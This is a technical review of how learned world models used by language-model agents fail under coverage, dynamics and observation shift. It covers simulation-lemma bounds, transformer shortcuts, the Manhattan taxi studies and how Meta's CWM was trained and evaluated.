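# How learned world models in language-model agents fail when tasks or environments change

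## What a learned world model is, and the ways its environment can change

A world model predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, have long built world models that predict images or rows of numbers. More recently, they have trained language models to predict states as text, so that a program working on files, websites or code can predict the result of an action without taking it. Such a model learns the environment's rules from recorded examples. It may predict similar examples almost perfectly and still make wrong predictions when the program starts to act differently or when someone updates the environment's software.

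### States, actions and transitions

By itself, a language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software runs some of that text as commands and feeds the results back to the model. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, call this software a harness. It includes tools, memory, permission limits and usually a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where a bad command can do little damage.

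An agent working in a Unix terminal might send the command `mv notes.txt archive`. The command is the action. The state is everything about the machine that affects the result, such as which files exist and who may change them. If `archive` is a folder, the file moves into it. If nothing of that name exists, the command renames the file to `archive`. In both cases, the machine's change from one state to another is called a transition. The rules that determine the transitions are the environment's dynamics.

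The terminal prints nothing in either case, so the agent's observation, meaning what it sees, contains less information than the state. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an experimental study of language models as simulators, makes the same point about ALFWorld, a text game set in a household. The text may never mention what is in a closed drawer, yet its contents affect what happens next.

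A line of Python works the same way. In an example from *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026), a program calls a function with `x` equal to 3, and the first line of the function is `y = x + 1`. That line is the action. Before it runs, the state holds `x = 3`; afterwards it also holds `y = 4`. An execution trace records each line a program executes and the values of the variables around it. In the shell, an agent picks its next command, but a program determines which of its lines runs next. A language model that simulates a program therefore has to predict both the next line and its effect, and it can fail at either.

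Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by some of the same people, put the definition in a formula:

ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ)

Here M is the world model, sₜ the state at time t and aₜ an action the agent is considering. The hat on ŝ marks a prediction. The prediction may describe the whole next state or only what has changed. Describing only the changes saves text when, for example, one click alters a single button on a long web page. A rollout is a chain of predictions made by feeding each predicted state back into M with another action. Nothing from the real environment corrects the predictions during a rollout.

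### What an agent uses predictions for

The most direct use of a world model is choosing between actions. The agent proposes several actions, the world model predicts the outcome of each, and a scoring rule picks the action with the best predicted outcome. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a software repair system whose model predicts a test report for each of several candidate patches. The system picks the patch with the best report before running the real tests, which take a lot of resources.

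An agent can also use a world model to check an irreversible action before taking it. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, checking out ends the task, so an agent cannot correct a wrong purchase. In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout first. The agents checked out only if the world model predicted success, and otherwise kept shopping.

A world model can also stand in for real websites and servers, which are slow to work with and in some cases costly, and generate whole practice sessions from which another agent learns.

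The harm from a wrong prediction depends on how the agent uses the world model. When the agent is choosing among candidates, it only needs to rank them correctly, so an error that affects them all equally does no harm. At a checkout, one false prediction of success is enough to cause harm. In training, the errors become part of the agent's behavior. The agent also changes as it learns and moves into states the simulator wasn't built for, which Li and colleagues call "coverage drift" in their survey.

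### Two things called a "code world model"

The term "learned world model" covers two different kinds of system. In one, a neural network makes the predictions. The main example is CWM (Code World Model), a 32-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in September 2025. It was trained partly on Python execution traces (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025, *CWM*). Given a program and a starting point, CWM predicts the trace step by step without running a Python interpreter. A language model of this kind is a trace-trained model.

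The other kind, a program world model, is ordinary software. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, give a language model the rules of a game and some recorded play, and the language model writes a Python program that simulates the game. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists what such a program contains. A function called `apply_action` returns the state after a move, and `get_legal_actions` returns the moves a player may make. Other functions return whose turn it is, the payoffs at the end and what each player can see. A search algorithm can call these functions repeatedly to look for a good move.

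The literature does not reliably distinguish neural world models from executable ones. Fu and colleagues discuss CWM and WorldCoder together under the heading "Execution-Trace World Modeling", although WorldCoder has a language model write and revise Python programs. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) does distinguish the two. *Code World Model* (2026) uses the phrase differently, for a system in which a coding agent updates a virtual world through code and a video model renders the result.

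Confusing the two kinds matters because they fail differently. A trace-trained model may get the same line right in one program and wrong in another. A program world model applies the same rule every time, so a mistaken rule causes errors wherever it applies, but a person or a language model can find the faulty line and rewrite it.

### Coverage, dynamics and observation shift

In coverage shift, the environment's rules stay the same, but the agent meets states or actions that were rare or absent in training. For example, a world model might be trained on shell sessions in which agents rarely used `git bisect`, a command that searches a project's history for the change that introduced a bug. If a new agent uses `git bisect` constantly, the command still works as it always did, but the training data contain too few examples of it.

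A date-parsing library might read 03/04/2026 as 4 March in one release and as 3 April in the next. The same call on the same input then gives a different result, so a prediction that was correct before the update is now wrong. This kind of change in the environment's rules is called a dynamics shift.

Observation shift changes how a state appears but not the rules of the environment. For example, a server that runs out of disk space might log `ERROR: disk full`, but after a change of logging tool it writes the same event as a structured record, with separate fields for severity and message. New wording or a switch to another programming language has the same effect. A prediction can be right about the state but wrong about the text, so scoring needs some care. Li and colleagues score predictions by exact match in *From Word to World* and note that this understates accuracy in the game TextWorld,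 where several wordings can describe one state.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) defines two of these formally. A shift in dynamics is a change between training and use in p(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A shift in observations is a change in p(o | s), the probability that state s produces observation o.

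Their scheme excludes most of what falls under coverage shift. They speak of a distributional shift only when one of the mechanisms that generate the interaction has changed, and none of these changes when an agent reaches thinly covered situations under the old rules. They do count a change in the starting states, which is coverage shift in the sense used above. Their definition is sensible for deciding whether the environment has changed. But someone who relies on a world model needs to know whether its predictions still hold, and thin coverage can make those predictions as inaccurate as a new rule can.

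Whether a change is in coverage or dynamics also depends on what counts as the state. If the state includes the date library's version number, the rules did not change, because the new version always read the day first and the training data just didn't include that version. But an agent that sees only its terminal often can't see the version number, so the rule appears to it to have changed.

An agent cannot always notice a shift by looking. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left side of its environment 70% of the time and has an accurate camera. Later, it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and the camera mirrors the picture. The agent sees "left" 70% of the time both before and after the change. It may discover the mirroring only once it moves.

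Robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence of robustness to the others, so it matters which kind a test covered. Wibowo and colleagues found that no method did best under every change across the benchmarks they reviewed and their own small experiments. None of the studies they mapped tested an observation shift. This work tested reinforcement-learning agents rather than language models that predict states, but the lack of observation-shift tests is a reason to be cautious about broad claims of robustness.

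Errors caused by a changed environment are separate from ordinary error, the mistakes a model makes on data like its training data. Rahmani found that CWM mishandles string operations even in short programs. These operations are common in Python, so a changed environment is probably not the cause. Measuring the effect of a shift requires first measuring ordinary error on new examples similar to the training data, then measuring how much the error increases after the shift.

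### When a rare action becomes common

Coverage shift can do a lot of damage even when the model and the rules stay the same. Suppose that one action makes up 1% of the steps in the training data, and that the model is wrong about it half the time but never wrong about anything else. The average error is then 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%. A test on fresh steps from the same source would show 99.5% accuracy, which most people would find satisfactory.

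Then a new agent uses the action in 30% of its steps. The average error rises thirtyfold, to 0.30 × 0.5, or 15%, although the model is no worse at any single action than before.

The difference is much larger over a rollout. If errors are independent, the chance of 20 correct predictions in a row is the chance of one correct prediction raised to the 20th power. That is 0.995²⁰, or about 90%, with the training mix and 0.85²⁰, or about 4%, with the new agent.

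The assumption that errors at different steps are independent is convenient but probably false. In a test where programs repeatedly shuffled the values of a few variables, Rahmani found that one wrong command corrupted every later state. The 90% and 4% figures don't change, because they count only rollouts with no errors, but the remaining rollouts get worse. If no rollout recovers from an error, then on average about 5% of the predicted states in a 20-step rollout are wrong with the training mix, and about 73% with the new agent.

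Errors can also cluster in some rollouts, which leaves more rollouts error-free. If the new agent uses the troublesome action at every step in 30% of its rollouts and never in the others, the error per step is still 15%, but about 70% of the rollouts contain no errors. The average error per step is not enough to distinguish these cases.

It also doesn't show which kind of shift occurred. Suppose the agent behaves as before, but an update changes a function that it calls in 10% of its steps and that the model had always predicted correctly. If all of those predictions are now wrong, the average error rises from 0.5% to 10.5%, and the share of 20-step rollouts without errors falls to about 11%. On a chart, this would look much like the first case.

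Something close to the first case occurs in practice. For most of the experiments in *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues trained their world models on sessions recorded from a single agent, OpenAI's GPT-4o. When weaker agents used these models, plans that had worked in the simulation tended to fail more often in the real environment than stronger agents' plans did. Li and colleagues attribute this to the weaker agents choosing poor actions that led outside the training data, while stronger agents behaved more like GPT-4o. Training on recordings from a wider range of agents is the obvious fix, but it would not help with the date library, where the old recordings are themselves out of date.

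## Theory and small models: why good prediction in training does not guarantee a correct model

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement-learning theory that Kearns and Singh first proved in 2002, bounds the gap between the reward a plan earns in the real environment and the reward an imperfect world model predicts for it. The bound grows with the model's error per step and roughly with the square of the number of steps that matter.

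### From one wrong step to a wrong plan

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it collects. Theorists usually give later rewards less weight, so a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value, where γ is slightly below 1. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the lemma for rewards between 0 and 1. If the model gets the rewards themselves right, the bound is:

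|V − V̂| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here V is the policy's real return and V̂ is the return the model predicts. The error ε is the distance between the real and predicted probabilities of the next state, in the state where that distance is largest. Half of ε is the share of probability that the model misplaces.

The horizon is squared because a longer plan has more steps at which a prediction can go wrong, and each wrong step can spoil more of the rewards that follow.

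Suppose a model predicts the correct next state 99.5% of the time in every state, so that ε is 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, and the lemma allows the predicted return to be off by up to 49.5. Lobel and Parr show that this is too pessimistic, because the lemma keeps adding new errors to rollouts that have already gone wrong. Their bound is about 33, and they construct an environment and a faulty model of it for which the error equals the bound exactly. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, the original bound is 495, which is useless for a return that can't exceed 100, while the tighter bound is 83.

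These figures are for predicting the return of one given policy. An agent that searches the model for the best plan and carries it out can fall short of the best real plan by up to twice as much, because one error may make a good plan look bad while another makes a bad plan look good.

### Where the error has to be small

In this form, the lemma requires a limit on the error in every state, which average accuracy on a test set doesn't provide. The model in the earlier example was 99.5% accurate on average, but ε is at least 1 for the one action it predicts badly, so the lemma's bound is about 5,000 on a scale of 100.

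Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version that uses an average instead:

|V − V̂| ≤ Vₘₐₓ/(1 − γ) × (average error on the states and actions the policy meets)

Vₘₐₓ is the largest possible return. Jiang describes the growth as linear in the horizon, but Vₘₐₓ itself grows linearly with the horizon, so the total growth is still quadratic. The more important change is that the average covers the states the policy visits in the real environment, whereas developers measure error on recorded data, which a different policy usually produced.

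Jiang relates the two averages through a coverage ratio, which is how many times more often a given state and action occur together under the new policy than in the recorded data. If the ratio never exceeds C, the new average error is at most C times the old one. The ratio for the troublesome action was 30, which accounts for the thirtyfold rise in error. For an action that never occurs in the data, the ratio is infinite, so the bound no longer limits the error. The model may still predict that action's outcome correctly, but its training error is no evidence that it will.

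Planning tends to make coverage worse. A search for the highest predicted reward favors actions that the model overrates, and the model can overrate actions most when they are rare in its training data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma with a separate term for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. The survey also explains that some researchers keep rollouts below about ten steps because the error bound grows with the square of the horizon. Short rollouts give errors less time to build up, but even the first step can fall outside the data.

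When an environment's dynamics change, a world model's error can be as large as its error under the old dynamics plus the size of the change.

### A flag that flips

These coverage arguments assume that the model predicts from the current state. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, reads the whole preceding sequence and can base its prediction on something other than the current state.

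A simple program might have one on/off flag, which each instruction either flips or leaves alone. This program is a small automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. The obvious way to simulate it is to go through the instructions in order and keep track of the flag.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) describes a faster solution, called a shortcut, that uses far fewer layers than the sequence has steps. A transformer processes all positions in a sequence in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. A single layer can add up all the flips so far and then convert the total to "odd" or "even".

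A shortcut can be perfectly correct. This one is weak in its last step because, in the paper's construction, the network has to memorize which totals are odd. In random sequences of 100 instructions, where half are flips on average, only about one sequence in a thousand contains more than 65 flips. The network therefore gets almost no practice with totals above 65, and a test on similar sequences will hardly ever include them.

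Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata, using random sequences of length 100. For each automaton, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences of the same kind. In the task of tracking a flag, they then changed how often the flag flipped, and accuracy fell as flips became more or less common than in training. Accuracy also fell sharply on longer sequences. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a stored state one step at a time, stayed at 100%.

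The usual coverage check would have missed this failure. If 90% of the instructions are flips, no combination of flag value and instruction is more than 1.8 times as common as it was in training, so the error of a model that predicted from the flag's current value could grow by at most a factor of 1.8. But the shortcut depends on the running total, which isn't part of the state, and totals near 90 are practically absent from the training data.

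### The limits of a single pass

Better data would help with the flag, but for some other automata, a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't be correct at every length, however it is trained. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that log-precision transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. In these transformers, the number of digits in each internal value grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A computer with enough parallel processors can solve any problem in TC⁰ in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input. The paper attributes the limit to the parallel design that makes transformers practical to train at very large scale.

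Tracking five objects as they repeatedly swap places is probably outside this class. Liu and colleagues show that no log-precision transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can do it for arbitrarily long sequences unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. Whether the two are equal is a major open question, but they are usually conjectured to differ. Rahmani used shuffling programs to test CWM on a similar task.

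In practice, this limit may matter only for very long sequences. Liu and colleagues also prove that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length can simulate any automaton. The transformer combines neighboring instructions in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, which takes about seven rounds for 100 instructions and 20 for a million. In their experiments, transformers with at most 16 layers tracked shuffles of five objects over 100 steps with more than 99% accuracy. One layer can easily compute the flag task, so the failures on that task came from thin coverage rather than from this limit.

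A model that writes out intermediate states is not limited to a single pass. If it writes the flag's value after each instruction and reads it back, each pass has to handle only one transition, and the number of passes grows with the program. Liu and colleagues trained transformers this way and also biased their attention toward recent text, to encourage them to use the last written value instead of counting from the start. Accuracy on the flag task then stayed perfect at other flip rates and on longer sequences.

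Trace-trained models also write out a program's state line by line, so the single-pass limit doesn't apply to a trace as a whole. But a predicted trace is a rollout, so errors can compound as the simulation lemma describes. A single line can also call a library function that runs thousands of steps. If the trace omits those steps, the model has to predict their combined result without writing them out.

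### What a robust agent must contain

Two theorems about agents seem more encouraging. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt prove that any agent that does nearly as well as possible under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. This holds regardless of the agent's design or training. The proof reconstructs the causal model from the policies the agent uses under the different changes.

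An agent can make accurate predictions without a causal model. Suppose high memory use and slow responses always occur together on a web server. As long as nobody intervenes, the agent can predict both without knowing which causes the other. But if an administrator caps memory use, the agent needs to know whether high memory use causes slow responses to predict how response times will change.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider new goals instead of new environments. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the state in full and can get from any state to any other, and that the rules never change. The agent must handle every goal made of up to n steps in sequence, including goals that offer alternatives. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Its policy alone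 then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof obtains the estimate by giving the agent choices between two goals. Suppose a command sometimes fails. The agent can aim for at most k successes in n attempts or for more than k, and its first action shows which goal it chose. A competent agent chooses the more likely goal, so the value of k at which its choice switches shows how often the command succeeds.

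If a command works 90% of the time, an agent with n = 51 and δ = 0.1 must contain an estimate of that rate accurate to within about 6 percentage points. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the same formula allows an error of almost 0.7 percentage points, nearly seven times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not have learned such rare transitions. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain a world model.

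They also tested the extraction on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption, yet the method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Both theorems establish what an agent must contain if it already succeeds across a wide range of goals or changes. They don't show that training a capable model on enough recorded data produces such an agent, so they don't guarantee that the trained model will have a correct world model. The transformers in the flag experiments scored more than 99% on held-out data but failed when the flips became more frequent.

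The 2025 theorem also does not cover dynamics shift, because it assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed. An agent could meet all the theorem's conditions before a library update and fail afterward. Richens and colleagues combine the two results to show that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

The theorem is more useful for showing that an agent is unreliable. If no accurate model of the common transitions can be recovered from an agent's behavior, the agent can't be reliable on all long goals, however well it does on short ones. Richens and colleagues add that an agent may not use the model encoded in its policy to plan. Their proof also doesn't cover environments that the agent only partly observes, such as most computers. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*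 (2026) argues for extending the result to these environments.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

In the best-known experiment on this gap between prediction and understanding, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*). Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and the turns in between, such as "north" or "southwest". The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the transformers saw only these sequences.

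Vafa and colleagues trained separate models on shortest routes, on shortest routes with some noise in the street lengths, and on random walks. All of them did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their predicted next turns were legal. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of origins and destinations 97% of the time.

A legal next turn is weak evidence of a correct map, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each 1,000 disks high. A model that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. The researchers therefore used a stricter test, which compares two routes that bring the taxi to the same intersection with the same destination ahead. A model with a correct map should allow the same continuations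 after both. The model trained on random walks scored 0.50 out of 1, and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10.

They also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions or needed flyovers above other streets. To check whether random errors could explain this, they added some to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one.

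Vafa and colleagues tested the models on detours by sometimes replacing a model's turn with a random legal one, always leaving a possible route to the destination. The streets did not change, so this was coverage shift. For the shortest-route model, replacing 1% of the turns cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The random-walk model, trained on far more varied routes, still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced. With three quarters replaced, that share fell to 74%, or to 51% if the replacement was always the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability.

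The same study gave seating puzzles to language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it judged further statements the same way after two sets of clues that left the same seatings possible. GPT-4 has long since been replaced, and its score does not show how well current models would do.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) challenge the conclusion about the map in a reply, *World Modeling in Transformers*, which examines the internal activity of the random-walk model. They could read the taxi's current position from this activity with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of the intersections. For 89% of legal moves, they could also read the correct next intersection. When they edited the internal position to a different intersection, the model usually chose the correct turn for the new location. They concluded that the model did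 have a good map and used it.

The error was in tracking the taxi's position on that map. The network stores thousands of intersections in a small number of overlapping directions. In unfamiliar situations, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for another intersection can exceed it. One such situation is when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. This accounts for 0.1% of positions under training conditions and 5.4% in the test that produced the strange map, a coverage ratio of about 54.

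Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the correct position signal after every move. Success on a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%, which supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the rides still failed. Their defense applies only to the random-walk model. They could reliably read the position at only 13% of intersections in the shortest-route model, which failed every ride in the detour test, so the original verdict still looks right for that model.

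Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), had already found that deeper networks did much better on the taxi task. They tested only trips that required no more planning ahead than the training data did, so that long trips wouldn't distort the assessment of the map. This restriction is reasonable for judging the map, but it removes much of the shift that an agent would face in use. In Beckmann and colleagues' severe detour test, success rose to about 78% with narrower 48-layer models, but these models' scores for consistency between equivalent routes stayed near 0.5.

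For someone who relies on a model's predictions, an accurate map is no better than a wrong one if the model loses track of its position. But such a model may need only more training on long, unusual routes to fix the problem, which Beckmann and colleagues suggest but did not test, whereas a model trained on shortest routes would first have to learn most of the map.

### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested whether a good predictor can use what it has learned for a different task. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

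All of these orbits follow Newton's law of gravity, so Vafa and colleagues trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces as examples. The predictions were poor. They then repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula to fit the model's answers. The formulas they found were nonsensical and differed for each of five samples of solar systems. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

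The comparison somewhat favors the other model, since the transformer had to infer masses and velocities from a list of coordinates. One can also predict an ellipse without calculating a force, as Kepler did before Newton. The experiment shows that near-perfect prediction of states is poor evidence that a model can answer a new question about the same system, though it doesn't show that the orbit predictions themselves would fail under some shift. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which another network recovered the law of gravity from orbital data, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

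They found a clue to what such models learn instead by training models on records of Othello games. These models often reconstructed the board incorrectly but still got the set of legal next moves exactly right. They tended to treat different boards as alike if the boards allowed the same moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping of intersections in the taxi model and consider it useful, because a model that has the taxi's position wrong will often still predict a legal turn. But a test that checks only legality will miss the mistake. A model trained on traces could likewise predict a plausible next line of a program while holding the wrong value for a variable, and the error would appear only when a later line used that value.

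## How Meta's Code World Model was trained, and what its data leave out

Meta trained CWM to write a variable's value into the trace each time it changes, so a wrong value is visible at the step where it arises. *CWM*, the technical report, lists the sources and filters of the training data in enough detail to show which programs, tools and kinds of state were rare or absent.

### From text to traces to agents

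In pre-training, CWM learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in 8 trillion tokens of mostly English text, about 30% of which was code. Meta's researchers argue that this kind of training teaches a model what code looks like but not what it does.

Meta introduced execution traces in the next stage, mid-training, which used another 5 trillion tokens. World-model data made up 30% of this mixture, about 1.5 trillion tokens, and consisted mainly of Python traces and recordings of agents working on software projects. Another 40% was general code. The remaining 30% repeated the pre-training mixture, which Meta found essential for maintaining CWM's scores on standard tests.

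Meta then fine-tuned the model on 100 billion tokens, including instructions, worked solutions and agent sessions. In the final stage, Meta used reinforcement learning to train CWM to repair software, solve programming-contest problems and answer math questions. CWM earned the full reward when its code passed the tests or its answer matched the known one.

During reinforcement learning, the training objective counted only the tokens CWM wrote, not the output of the commands it ran, so this stage did not directly train CWM to predict its environment. A third of the data at this stage repeated the fine-tuning mixture, about 30% of which came from mid-training, so some training in prediction continued. But CWM must have learned to predict transitions mostly in mid-training.

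### A three-line function as a trace

*Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several Meta researchers among its authors, describes how to record a trace. The Python interpreter can call a recording function whenever a program reaches a new line, enters or leaves a function, or raises an error. The recording function saves the source line and the local variables of the function currently running.

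Take this function:

```python
def f(a):
    b = a + 1
    return a * b
```

For the call `f(3)`, the trace has four steps:

| Event | Local variables before the line runs | Source line | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| call | `a` is 3 | `def f(a):` | |
| line | `a` unchanged | `b = a + 1` | |
| line | `a` unchanged, `b` is 4 | `return a * b` | |
| return | not listed | `return a * b` | 12 |

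Special markers separate these parts in the text that CWM reads and writes, and two dots mean that a value has not changed. Choosing the next line is easy in this function, but in a loop or an `if` statement CWM has to work out which branch the program takes.

The format makes CWM go through a program in order. Beck and colleagues point out that CWM can't jump to a distant line in a fixed amount of time, or work backward from a result to the inputs that produced it. They trained their own models to do both.

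### Where the examples come from

Most of the traces come from single functions. Meta collected Python functions from online sources and generated inputs for them. Some inputs came from Llama 3 70B, an earlier Meta language model, and others from fuzzing (trying automatically varied values). This produced over 120 million traced functions. The model's download page, *Code World Model (CWM)*, lists "over 200 million memory traces". The figures might differ because a function run on two inputs yields two traces, but Meta does not explain the difference.

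Programming contests were a second source of traces. Meta had a language model write 262,000 solutions, with a balance of correct and incorrect ones, so the traces include programs with bugs. Meta then discarded every trace with more than 10,000 executed lines or more than a megabyte of data, which left 33,000 programs, about one in eight. Beck and colleagues give the pre-filter figure of 262,000 when they list CWM's trace sources.

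Meta also traced the unit tests of more than 21,000 repository images, which are copies of software projects with everything they need to run. For some projects, it tried up to 40 older commits, or saved versions, and kept at most four so that no project would dominate the data. This gave about 70,000 traced commits. Some older commits couldn't run with the libraries installed for the current one.

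Meta used Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, to retell the traces in plain language so that they would be closer to ordinary reasoning. Meta kept about 75 million versions whose final output still matched the original trace.

The agent recordings came from ForagerAgent, which has a language model work on a software task and records each command and the computer's reply. Meta collected 3 million of these sessions, or trajectories, from 3,150 repositories, about 950 per repository. In 55% of them, the agent tried to fix a real reported issue. In the rest, Meta had created the bug, for example by swapping two variables or deleting a return statement. CWM learned to predict both the commands and the replies, although Meta left a random half of the replies out of the training objective because they varied so little.

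### What is missing

All the execution traces come from Python programs. In later reinforcement learning, Meta added contest problems in Rust, Go, Java and JavaScript to those in Python and C++. CWM therefore practiced writing code in the added languages but got no execution traces from them, and Meta reports no test of line-by-line prediction outside Python.

The traces also omit global variables and external side effects such as changes to files. Suppose a function adds 1 to a global counter and returns the new value. Two calls with the same local variables return 1 and then 2, and nothing in the recorded state explains the difference. CWM could sometimes infer the counter's value from earlier lines of the trace, if they are available. More traces of the same kind wouldn't supply the missing state. The agent sessions fill part of this gap, because the computer's output often shows what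 is in a file.

For some traces, Meta also left out the source code of outside libraries. In one demonstration, CWM received only a few statements about what an imported function should return. It inferred that the function adds two numbers and generated a correct trace of code it had never been shown. This ability is useful for writing new programs, but if a library changes and its code isn't in the prompt, CWM has to rely on the old behavior or guess.

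The way Meta traced older commits makes this more likely, because each project ran with one set of installed libraries. CWM's training data would therefore rarely include the same code giving different results under two releases of a library. Different projects may have used different releases, which would add some variety, but Meta doesn't report how much.

The length filter on contest programs probably matters less than it seems. In Meta's function data, an average step takes about 29 tokens plus a few markers, so CWM's limit of 131,072 tokens fits roughly 4,000 steps. A trace of 10,000 lines wouldn't fit anyway. But the filter tilts the contest data toward programs that finish quickly, which should make long rollouts less reliable.

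All these omissions are documented. Their effects on CWM's predictions are inferred, because Meta did not test CWM on programs that depend on a changing global variable or an updated library, and did not report accuracy by program length.

The agent data have a different weakness, which is that just two language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3-235B, chose all the actions, and both used the same tools to create, edit and view files and to run commands in Bash, a Unix shell. Li and colleagues' work on simulators trained mostly on GPT-4o sessions suggests what may happen when a different agent takes over.

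Meta kept sessions in which the agent failed, so CWM was trained on the results of bad edits and mistaken commands. It also removed sessions whose actions were too similar to those in other sessions from the same repository. These steps widen the data's coverage, but the mistakes in it still come from two particular models.

Some evidence suggests that CWM depends on familiar formats. Reinforcement learning used a new format that combined written reasoning with tool calls. Despite the millions of agent sessions in mid-training, early versions of CWM made so many format errors that they solved hardly any software issues. Meta had to collect successful sessions in the new format and add them to the fine-tuning data. Over successive rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real repository issues to fix, rose from 30% to 37% and then 43%.

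The final score of Meta's Code World Model (CWM) on SWE-bench Verified was 53.9% with Meta's full set of tools but 42.1% with Bash alone, although Meta had switched off the extra tools in half of the software tasks in the later part of reinforcement learning. With two harnesses built by other groups, the scores were between 36.0% and 42.6%. The lower score with Bash alone contrasts with Meta researcher Jacob Kahn's description of CWM as "a very Bash-oriented model" in a talk titled *Code World Model*. Meta warns on the download page that CWM's output quality may drop significantly without a suitable system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a session.

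These results measure how well CWM acts, so they are only indirect evidence about its predictions. The outside harnesses also differ from Meta's in ways other than their tools. Still, CWM loses a fifth of its score when a file editor is removed, so the skill it learned depends on its tools.

### Do traces help with other tasks?

To find out what each kind of data contributed, Meta ran an ablation, comparing smaller models (8 billion parameters) trained with and without particular data. Meta pre-trained them all on the same 6 trillion tokens, then mid-trained each on 1 trillion tokens of a different mixture. It then fine-tuned them all, but did not use reinforcement learning.

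CruxEval-O is a benchmark of 800 short Python functions whose output a model must predict. In its counterpart, CruxEval-I, the model must find an input that produces a given output. Meta ran both tests right after mid-training and SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning. Pull requests, the first ingredient, are proposed changes to a project's code.

| Data added in mid-training | CruxEval-O (%) | CruxEval-I (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
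|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| pull requests | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| pull requests and traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| pull requests, traces and agent sessions | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

Adding traces raised the CruxEval-O score by 29 points, far too much to be chance. But a trace ends in the function's output, so the traces contain almost exactly what this test requires the model to predict. The gain was only about 6 points when the model had to reason from output to input, and there was none when it had to repair software.

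Meta gives no error bars for these scores and doesn't say how many times it ran each test. The 22.1% score may be an average, since a single run can't solve 110.5 of 500 issues. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

Their agents were larger than Meta's 8-billion-parameter models, so the range may not carry over exactly. But judged by that range, 18.6% and 18.4% are indistinguishable, and traces could have raised or lowered the score by a point or two undetected. The 3.7-point gain after Meta added agent sessions is also within the range of chance, but other evidence supports it. With the agent sessions, the model's average prediction error on recorded attempts at SWE-bench issues fell from 0.38 to 0.29, while traces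 alone had left it almost unchanged.

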